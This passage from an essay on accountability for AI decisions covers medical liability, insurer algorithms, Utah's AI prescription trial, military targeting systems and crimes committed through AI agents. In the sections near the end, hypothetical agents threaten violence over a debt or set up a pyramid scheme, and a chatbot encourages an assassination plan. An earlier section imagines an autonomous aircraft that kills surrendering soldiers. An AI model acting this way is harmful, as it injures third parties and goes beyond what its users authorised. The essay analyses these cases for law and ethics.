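The order in which the radiologist and the AI read the scan also affects how jurors judge liability. In a follow-up study published in *Nature Health* in 2026, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that had caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged the scan first and the radiologist then judged it normal. In the other, she read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less inclined to hold her liable if she had read the scan twice.

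Reading the scan first without the AI takes extra time, but it is a precaution against automation bias, so the jurors had some reason to treat it as a sign of care. Neither study can predict actual verdicts, which jurors reach after hearing expert testimony and discussing the case. According to AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, nobody has tested whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

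Fear of liability could change medical practice long before the law is settled. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for rejecting a correct warning may order tests whenever the AI flags a scan, much as elected bail judges detained more defendants before elections. Her patients would then have more unnecessary biopsies, and her review would add little to the AI's assessment.

### What medical bodies expect of doctors

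Medical regulators mostly put the final responsibility on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the authorities that license American doctors. Under its 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a doctor who uses AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting them. The federation considers a doctor who applies no human judgement to an AI's output to have violated her professional duties. Britain's General Medical Council similarly holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI.

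The American Medical Association, the largest professional body for American doctors, proposes a division of liability that favours its members. Under its policy, doctors should use clinical judgement, but the developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and wrong diagnoses, and carry insurance for them. If a hospital forces doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing the risk, the hospital should be liable.

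These positions are partly compatible, because the federation is concerned with a doctor's professional duties and the association mainly with who pays. A radiologist could owe her patient an explanation for a missed cancer while the developer compensated him. The two positions conflict over black-box systems, because a doctor cannot give her own reasons for following advice she cannot assess.

### Insurers and the clinician's signature

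In the United States, an insurer may decide whether a patient gets the treatment a doctor recommends, because it can refuse to pay for care it does not consider medically necessary. Many insurers use software to help them decide.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An AI tool may assist, but it may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Software can still approve care by itself.

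It makes sense that California's law requires a clinician for refusals but not for approvals. A wrongful refusal can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money, which it already has good reason to avoid. The law therefore uses scarce clinicians where they protect patients most. The Montreal Declaration's clause on final decisions does not distinguish between decisions that help someone and decisions that harm them.

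The most prominent lawsuit on this subject concerns nH Predict, an algorithm built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

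When the suit began in November 2023, Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that it could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that its medical directors apply the official criteria.

The complaint over nH Predict alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Critics often cite the first figure as the system's error rate, but out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower. The low appeal rate is troubling in itself, though,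 because an insurer loses little from a wrong denial that nobody challenges.

Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, thinks naviHealth's internal documents are among the most important evidence. According to the documents, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days that its nH Predict algorithm projected, and employees who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, employees had very little freedom to depart from the projections, however long they spent on a file.

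In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. It allowed the claims that UnitedHealth had breached its contracts and its duty of good faith, because the company had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the coverage decisions. By late September 2026, according to Potter, the court had also forced the company to turn over internal information. The court had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

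SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private form of the public insurance for older people, and federal law overrides most state rules for these plans. Federal rules also require a suitable health professional to review refusals made on medical grounds. If the allegations are true, many cases were still decided according to naviHealth's targets despite this requirement.

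Another suit concerns very short reviews by doctors at Cigna, another large insurer. Potter reports that a system called PxDx allegedly let them deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody can consider a patient's history in one second, so a doctor who worked this way in California would break SB 1120 despite having a licence.

Such a signature is worthless as a medical check, but it identifies someone whom a patient, a court or a licensing board can question, and the time records can help prove that nobody read the file. It also affects who deserves blame. A doctor who signs 3,600 denials in an hour knows that he has not checked them, whereas the loan officer with a faulty score of 560 may have had no reason to doubt it. Not knowing the patients' circumstances is no excuse for the doctor, because he chose not to learn them. The managers who designed the process share the blame,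 and a law that punished only the doctor who signed would leave them free to hire another.

### When the AI diagnoses better

These examples support better human review, but they do not show that a human should always decide. The strongest evidence against that requirement is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In the study, described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO made the correct diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

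If a doctor has the final say over such a system, she can correct its mistakes but can also reject its correct answers. Let a be the share of its correct diagnoses that she accepts, and c the share of its wrong ones that she puts right. On the hard cases, their combined accuracy is

0.83a + 0.17c

A doctor with the final say will be right more often than the AI, which is right in 83 per cent of cases, only if she corrects more of its wrong diagnoses than she rejects of its right ones. If she rejects one correct diagnosis in ten, 8.3 patients in every 100 lose a correct diagnosis. To make up for that, she would have to correct 49 per cent of the AI's errors, which is a lot to expect of someone who solves 36 per cent of such cases by herself. On the emergency cases, she would need to correct 40 per cent. Unless she knows when to defer, giving her the last word will lead to more wrong diagnoses.

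Defenders of the doctor's role reply that care involves more than simulated diagnosis. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and hide how much they drink, which a simulation may not capture. A doctor can also notice that someone looks much sicker than his test results suggest. The physicians in the study were generalists, who would normally send a baffling case to a specialist. A correct diagnosis also does not settle the treatment, since one patient with a slow-growing cancer may want surgery and another may prefer to leave it alone.

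The last point would hold even if AI improved. Future tests may well show that AI can also handle unreliable patients and physical examinations, but the choice between surgery and waiting would still depend on what the patient wants. That is a good reason for a person to help decide on treatment, though the patient has the best claim to decide. It is a weaker reason to let a doctor overrule a diagnosis that is more likely to be right than her own.

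A hospital could separate diagnosis from the choice of treatment. The AI's diagnosis would stand unless the doctor could point to specific evidence against it, such as a symptom omitted from the analysis. The doctor and patient would then choose the treatment. This arrangement is compatible with the Montreal clause if the choice of treatment counts as the final decision. It would also change malpractice law, because once most hospitals relied on such a system, a doctor who rejected its diagnosis without a reason would be departing from the standard of care.

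### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's decision. A state programme that can suspend rules for AI companies allows Doctronic, an online health service, to use AI this way. The AI confirms the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

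Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the rules and three planned phases.

| Phase | Renewals covered | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals, once a month |

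From the second phase on, no doctor makes the final decision in a routine case. A later review can reveal a pattern of errors, but by then a patient may have taken the wrong medicine for weeks. The pharmacist is the last person who can stop a renewal before the patient receives the medicine, by referring it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Doctronic justified the plan by the shortage of primary care doctors, which affects all but five of Utah's counties at least in part. The shortage resembles Matthias's example of a clinic with no pathologist, and it is probably the best case for the Montreal clause's exception for "circumstance".

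If a renewal harms someone, Doctronic is most likely to pay. Under the agreement, patients keep their legal remedies against the company, which must also cover any claims against the state agencies involved. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the programme must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm's commentary on JD Supra, says that the law on AI's part in care decisions is still unsettled and that this insurance may influence how courts develop it.

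Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and Utah officials cite this as proof that an "accountable practitioner" is behind each order. Yet under the agreement, the state licensing authority will not take action for unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and serves only as the named prescriber. This protects doctors from becoming moral crumple zones, but it also gives patients less accountability than the name on the prescription suggests. A patient could still sue the doctor, but would struggle to show that someone who never saw the case had handled it carelessly.

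Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had begun. It objected to the programme in a letter dated 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The next day, the officials refused to suspend the trial on the grounds that doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They added that the AI would have to prove safe in each phase before the next could begin, and that doctors would still check a random sample of renewals in the final phase.

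The state has since removed two drugs from the approved list, the heart medicine flecainide and the sedative butalbital. It also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total, before that group can move to the second phase. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an undated page, lists the trial as still in the first phase, with no serious safety incidents reported. The trial's original term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

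The trial has not yet produced much evidence about renewals without a doctor. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, most disagreements involved mild risks, and the AI tended to be too cautious. These results are encouraging, but a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may defer to it, which would inflate the agreement rate. Also, 250 prescriptions are too few to reveal a dangerous error that occurs once in several thousand.

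Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health, which may use AI to issue first prescriptions for mild acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. The treatments are creams and gels, so most mistakes should be minor and reversible.

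Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 malpractice article, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own laws. The Nolla system might be a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and federal law might allow only licensed humans to prescribe. KUER, Utah's public radio station, reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial.

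## Military targeting and the rule that humans decide to kill

A state can reasonably experiment with letting AI prescribe an acne cream, because most mistakes with one are minor and reversible. A mistaken killing is grave and irreversible, and the Montreal Declaration requires that humans always make the decision to kill, with no exception for a lack of time or staff. Armies use AI in two ways that test this rule.

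In the first case, a system recommends a target and a person approves it. Software combines satellite images, radar and intercepted messages, and shows an officer a building that it rates as a likely command post. The officer approves the strike, and a missile flies to the building's coordinates. The missile may steer itself, but it cannot pick a different building.

In the second, the weapon selects and strikes the target by itself. A commander might send a drone to circle over a valley for two hours and attack any enemy radar that switches on. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, works roughly like this. The commander chooses the kind of target, the area and the time, but the drone's sensors and software determine which radar it hits, and nobody examines that radar before the strike.

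### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used a system of the first type, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a decision-support program that identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons to attack them. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. It also uses language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

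Press accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest that an officer then adds to a target list is effectively a recommended target.

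*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds, though each target may have been reviewed for longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners had prepared some of them years earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators still have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and that he expects mistakes as a result.

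### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written soon afterwards, describes three missiles striking in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second hit. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there has been no final count.

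The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by 26 November 2026, so the fullest official findings come from the United Nations. In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that this rules out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The finding does not mean that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

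The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and urged it to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and attributed "recklessness" to the United States, as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). Reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

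Most of what the public knows about the American investigation comes from unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. A source told Hürriyet Daily News that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

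The building had once belonged to the Guard's naval base. According to Just Security, sometime between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The DIA still labelled it as part of the base ten years later. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

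A more serious allegation followed in July, when sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets and appeared repeatedly. The claim that commanders bypassed the warnings matters most for deciding who is to blame, but it rests on a few anonymous sources. Another US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

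The evidence that AI caused the strike is weak. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The people Albergotti interviewed blamed the humans who compile target lists, and he argues that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the change. Later press reports, which O'Connor summarises, included over-reliance on AI among the causes. Just Security suggests how both accounts could be true. If Maven imported the DIA's old label without checking it, the software did not create the error but may have made it look like the result of fresh analysis.

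The companies' statements do little to settle this. Palantir, which has an obvious interest in the answer, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

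### Who approved the strike

No official account names the people who approved the attack. American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the damage. According to Just Security, the process probably failed in the second phase, when staff must confirm that a proposed target is lawful and that the information about it is up to date. Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commanders in the chain of approval share this duty.

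Adding more reviewers does not help much if they all rely on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base will conclude that the military may attack it. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look at targets again in the last day or two before a strike, but people with outdated information and no older photographs for comparison would have had little reason to doubt this target. A check outside the target database would have been far more useful, because the school had been online for years and a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

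As far as is publicly known, humans approved the Minab strike, so it complied with the literal wording of the clause on killing. They presumably expected to kill people at a naval base, so they decided to kill, even though they were wrong about who was inside. The clause requires a human to decide but not to check, and unlike the clause on final decisions, it does not require the decision to be informed. If the CNN sources are right, the commanders knew they were not well informed and went ahead anyway.

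It is also unclear how many decisions there were. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile, when parents were already getting calls to collect their children, or whether the military had programmed all three missiles in advance. If it had, one approval covered the whole attack and no human could respond to what the first missile had revealed.

Leaders' decisions had affected the risk to civilians long before anyone approved a target. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled it back soon after taking office in 2025, according to The Public's Radio. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. He thinks checking the results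 afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Central Command had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July, although an official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel's Lavender system reportedly recommended individual people as targets, rather than buildings like the one at Minab. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. By their account, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Commanders chose the score at which someone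 became a target, much as the bank in the loan case chose 620, and a lower threshold produced more targets.

The officers said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have been militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was male. This could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man using a militant's old phone.

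Sixty 20-second reviews take only 20 minutes, so lack of time can hardly be the whole explanation. The officers said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a recommendation. They also said the army permitted strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it said it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The two accounts conflict directly on what Lavender does, but less on the reviews, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. The six officers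 cannot speak for the whole army, but they had first-hand knowledge of the work.

If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second approval was probably not a decision to kill in the Declaration's sense. The officer knew that somebody would probably die if he approved, and he could have refused. But he did not consider whether the man was a militant, and the justification for killing him depended on that. His commanders had effectively settled that question for thousands of people at once when they chose the threshold and stopped requiring a closer look.

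A sensible reading of the clause would require the person who approves a strike to form their own view that the target is lawful, using evidence that could lead them to say no. If any human approval counted as a decision to kill, the clause would permit almost every system that has an approval button. European regulators already count a loan decision as human only if the loan officer has a real influence on the result, and it would be strange to require less when the result is a death. Under the stricter reading, the Lavender approvals violated the clause. Minab is a harder case, because analysts probably did examine that site properly once, when it was still part of a base.

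Soldiers do not have time for such care when a missile launcher is about to fire, but they do when the target is a house or a school, which will still be there in an hour.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

When a weapon selects its own target, there is no human approval to examine. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their wish to surrender. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for attackers.

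Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong people, or if it has since learned from experience in ways they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not order the attack on the surrendering soldiers, and the more freedom the machine has, the less his orders explain its behaviour. The machine cannot be responsible either, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.

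Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to answer for what they do. He also held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, because armies owe this much respect to the people they kill. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias had described much the same gap in responsibility three years earlier but thought it unrealistic to give up the machines.

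The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) points out that armies already divide responsibility along a chain of command, where superiors set limits on how others act. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over a valley knows what it attacks, where and for how long. If it destroys a civilian airport's radar, he is at fault even if he didn't pick that target himself, because he should have found out that the airport was there.

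Sparrow anticipated this reply. He wrote that armies treat an autonomous weapon like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He objected that a shell does not choose its target, and that if a weapon really makes its own choices, at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for them.

Both sides can be right about different weapons. The reply works well for a drone with a narrow task and a known error rate, which is not autonomous enough for Sparrow's argument to apply. It works badly for his imaginary aircraft, which did something no test had suggested it would do. The commander might still be to blame for using a weapon he did not understand, but that is a different wrong from killing prisoners. Someone could also accept that nobody is to blame for the killings but deny that this makes using the weapon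 wrong, since soldiers already use munitions that sometimes fail through nobody's fault. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a death with nobody to blame is worse when a machine chose the victim.

### What a commander has to know

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable for crimes they failed to stop. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies this doctrine to military commanders with effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. A commander is liable if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. Commanders therefore cannot protect themselves by avoiding reports. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as ministers,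 who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

This doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons well, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander for his own decision to launch it. The relevant knowledge would then be of what the drone attacks, how often it makes mistakes and which civilians are nearby.

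The doctrine may not apply to the Minab commanders either. Just Security called a war crimes conviction unlikely, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It also called command responsibility unlikely without evidence that someone had warned the commanders. The analysis applied the more lenient test for civilian superiors to military commanders, but its conclusion may still be right, because commanders can't be liable for failing to stop a crime if no subordinate committed one.

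The allegation about bypassed warnings came later and points to the commanders' own conduct. Someone who overrides an alert that a file is out of date knowingly takes a risk, which fits the UN mission's finding of recklessness. But a warning that a file is old is much weaker than a warning that the target is a school. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. The question may never come before the International Criminal Court, since the United States has not joined it.

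Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and at least negligently failed to perform it, but not that they intended to hit a school. The offence applies only to members of the armed forces, so it would not cover a civilian analyst, a contractor or the Defense Secretary. The United States could compensate the families, as the UN mission urged, without convicting anyone.

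### Human judgment and human control

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must normally review one before the military develops it and again before it enters service. Some kinds are exempt, including certain systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

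"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the right level of judgment may differ between weapons and situations. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has explained that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can therefore exercise all the necessary judgment before launch.

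Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". In its 18 November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, called on states to preserve such control. States have not agreed on a definition, but the phrase usually implies that people can predict what the weapon will do, limit where and how long it operates, and step in while it is working.

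Suppose a commander releases drones to hunt for missile launchers across a province for ten hours, with no radio link. He might satisfy the American standard if he had good reasons and the drones had passed their tests. He would probably fail most versions of meaningful human control, because he could not stop an attack if refugees entered the area. If "the decision to kill" in the Montreal clause means a decision about a particular target, the clause is stricter than both standards, since neither necessarily requires a human to choose each target.

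Also, the directive applies to weapons, whereas Maven is planning software. The missiles that hit the school flew to coordinates that people had approved, so rules for autonomous weapons would have made little difference.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Jurist reported that the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

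The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that that law was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The delegates instead gave an existing group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

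Even a binding protocol might not cover systems like Maven and Lavender. Under the UN definition that Jurist cites, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and an officer's approval of a recommendation counts as intervention even if it takes only 20 seconds. The experts could draft something broader, such as a minimum standard for human review of recommended targets. But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia could block a binding text again in 2028.

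## Offences committed through AI agents

At Minab, as far as anyone knows, people approved the target before the missiles flew. But an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can send a message or enter a computer before anyone knows it will. When such an act is an offence, the fourth clause of the Montreal Declaration's responsibility principle holds people responsible if they authorised the AI system to commit it or negligently allowed it to.

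### Threats over a debt

In a hypothetical case, a customer owes a builder £4,000. The builder gives an AI agent access to her email and tells it to recover the money. The agent writes to the customer that two men will come and break his arm unless he pays by Friday.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, it is an offence in England to send a message threatening death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry out the threat, or is reckless about whether the recipient will fear this. If an AI agent sends such a message, its builder's guilt therefore depends on her state of mind.

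| What the builder did | Her state of mind | Guilty of the threats offence? | Responsible under the Montreal clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to threaten him with violence | Intention | Yes | Yes, because she authorised it |
| Knew it had threatened another customer, and let it carry on because he had paid | Recklessness | Probably | Yes, because she was at least negligent |
| Ignored the developer's warning about threats and never looked at its messages | Negligence | No | Yes |
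| Chose a well-tested agent, allowed only polite reminders and checked its messages daily | No fault | No | No |

The first case is the simplest, and the builder's written instructions to the agent would be good evidence of what she wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar real cases, in which people tried to use the company's Claude models for scams, fraud and cyberattacks.

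A reckless person knows about a risk and unreasonably takes it, whereas a negligent person may overlook it. If the builder avoided the agent's messages because she suspected it was making threats, a court might treat her as if she had known. Lawyers call such avoidance wilful blindness. The second case is only probable because a court would also have to accept that she "sent" a message she had never seen.

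The Montreal clause goes further than most criminal law in the third case. Nobody can commit theft, fraud or blackmail by carelessness alone. Carelessness can be enough for some other offences, such as careless driving and, in England, manslaughter by gross negligence. English harassment law also covers people who ought to have known that their conduct was harassment. If the agent had written to the customer repeatedly, the careless builder might be guilty of that offence, provided the court counted the agent's messages as her conduct.

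A separate, lesser offence of failing to supervise an agent would describe the careless builder's fault more accurately than holding the builder responsible for the threats. English law already has similar offences for companies, which can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud by people who work for them if they lacked proper procedures against it.

An agent may also commit a worse offence than the one its user ordered. Suppose the builder told it to threaten to publish embarrassing photographs, and it threatened violence instead. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests that a user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if she foresaw it as possible. He relies on an English rule about accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016, and foreseeing an accomplice's crime is now only evidence of having intended it. The change may not matter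 for the threats offence, because recklessness is enough.

### Innocent agents

Under criminal law, someone who gets a crime done by a person who does not know what he is doing, or who is too young or too ill to be guilty, is as guilty as if she had done it herself. Lawyers call the go-between an innocent agent. The builder might object that the AI agent made the threat, not her, but the law rejected this argument long ago for human go-betweens.

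Krook illustrates the doctrine with the case of Saunders, a sixteenth-century Englishman who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife was innocent because she knew nothing about the poison. Saunders was guilty of murder, although he had not handed the child the apple and had meant to kill only his wife.

A prosecutor may not need this doctrine for software, because a court can treat the agent as the builder's tool, like a timer on a bomb. The doctrine matters more when an AI agent hires people. Krook describes a website, RentAHuman, where agents can advertise physical errands. One advertisement asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a club door in Barcelona. An agent could divide a crime into errands that each look as harmless as that one.

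If the builder's agent paid a courier to deliver the threat in a sealed envelope, and he did not know what was inside, the courier would be innocent. He could be guilty as an accomplice if the agent had told him. He might also be guilty, through wilful blindness, if he guessed what was inside and asked no questions.

Sometimes the human commits the crime and the software encourages it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". He took a crossbow onto royal grounds, where police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. The chatbot could not be guilty, and the judge did not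 consider whether the company behind it was liable.

The innocent agent doctrine finds the guilty person behind an innocent one. It cannot help if everyone involved is innocent.

### Crimes that no human intended

In Krook's main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company, arrange its finances and run meetings. The user, who is shocked when he returns weeks later, did not intend a crime. The developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may have thought the business was genuine. The agent is not a legal person. Krook concludes that a crime has occurred but no one is responsible for it.

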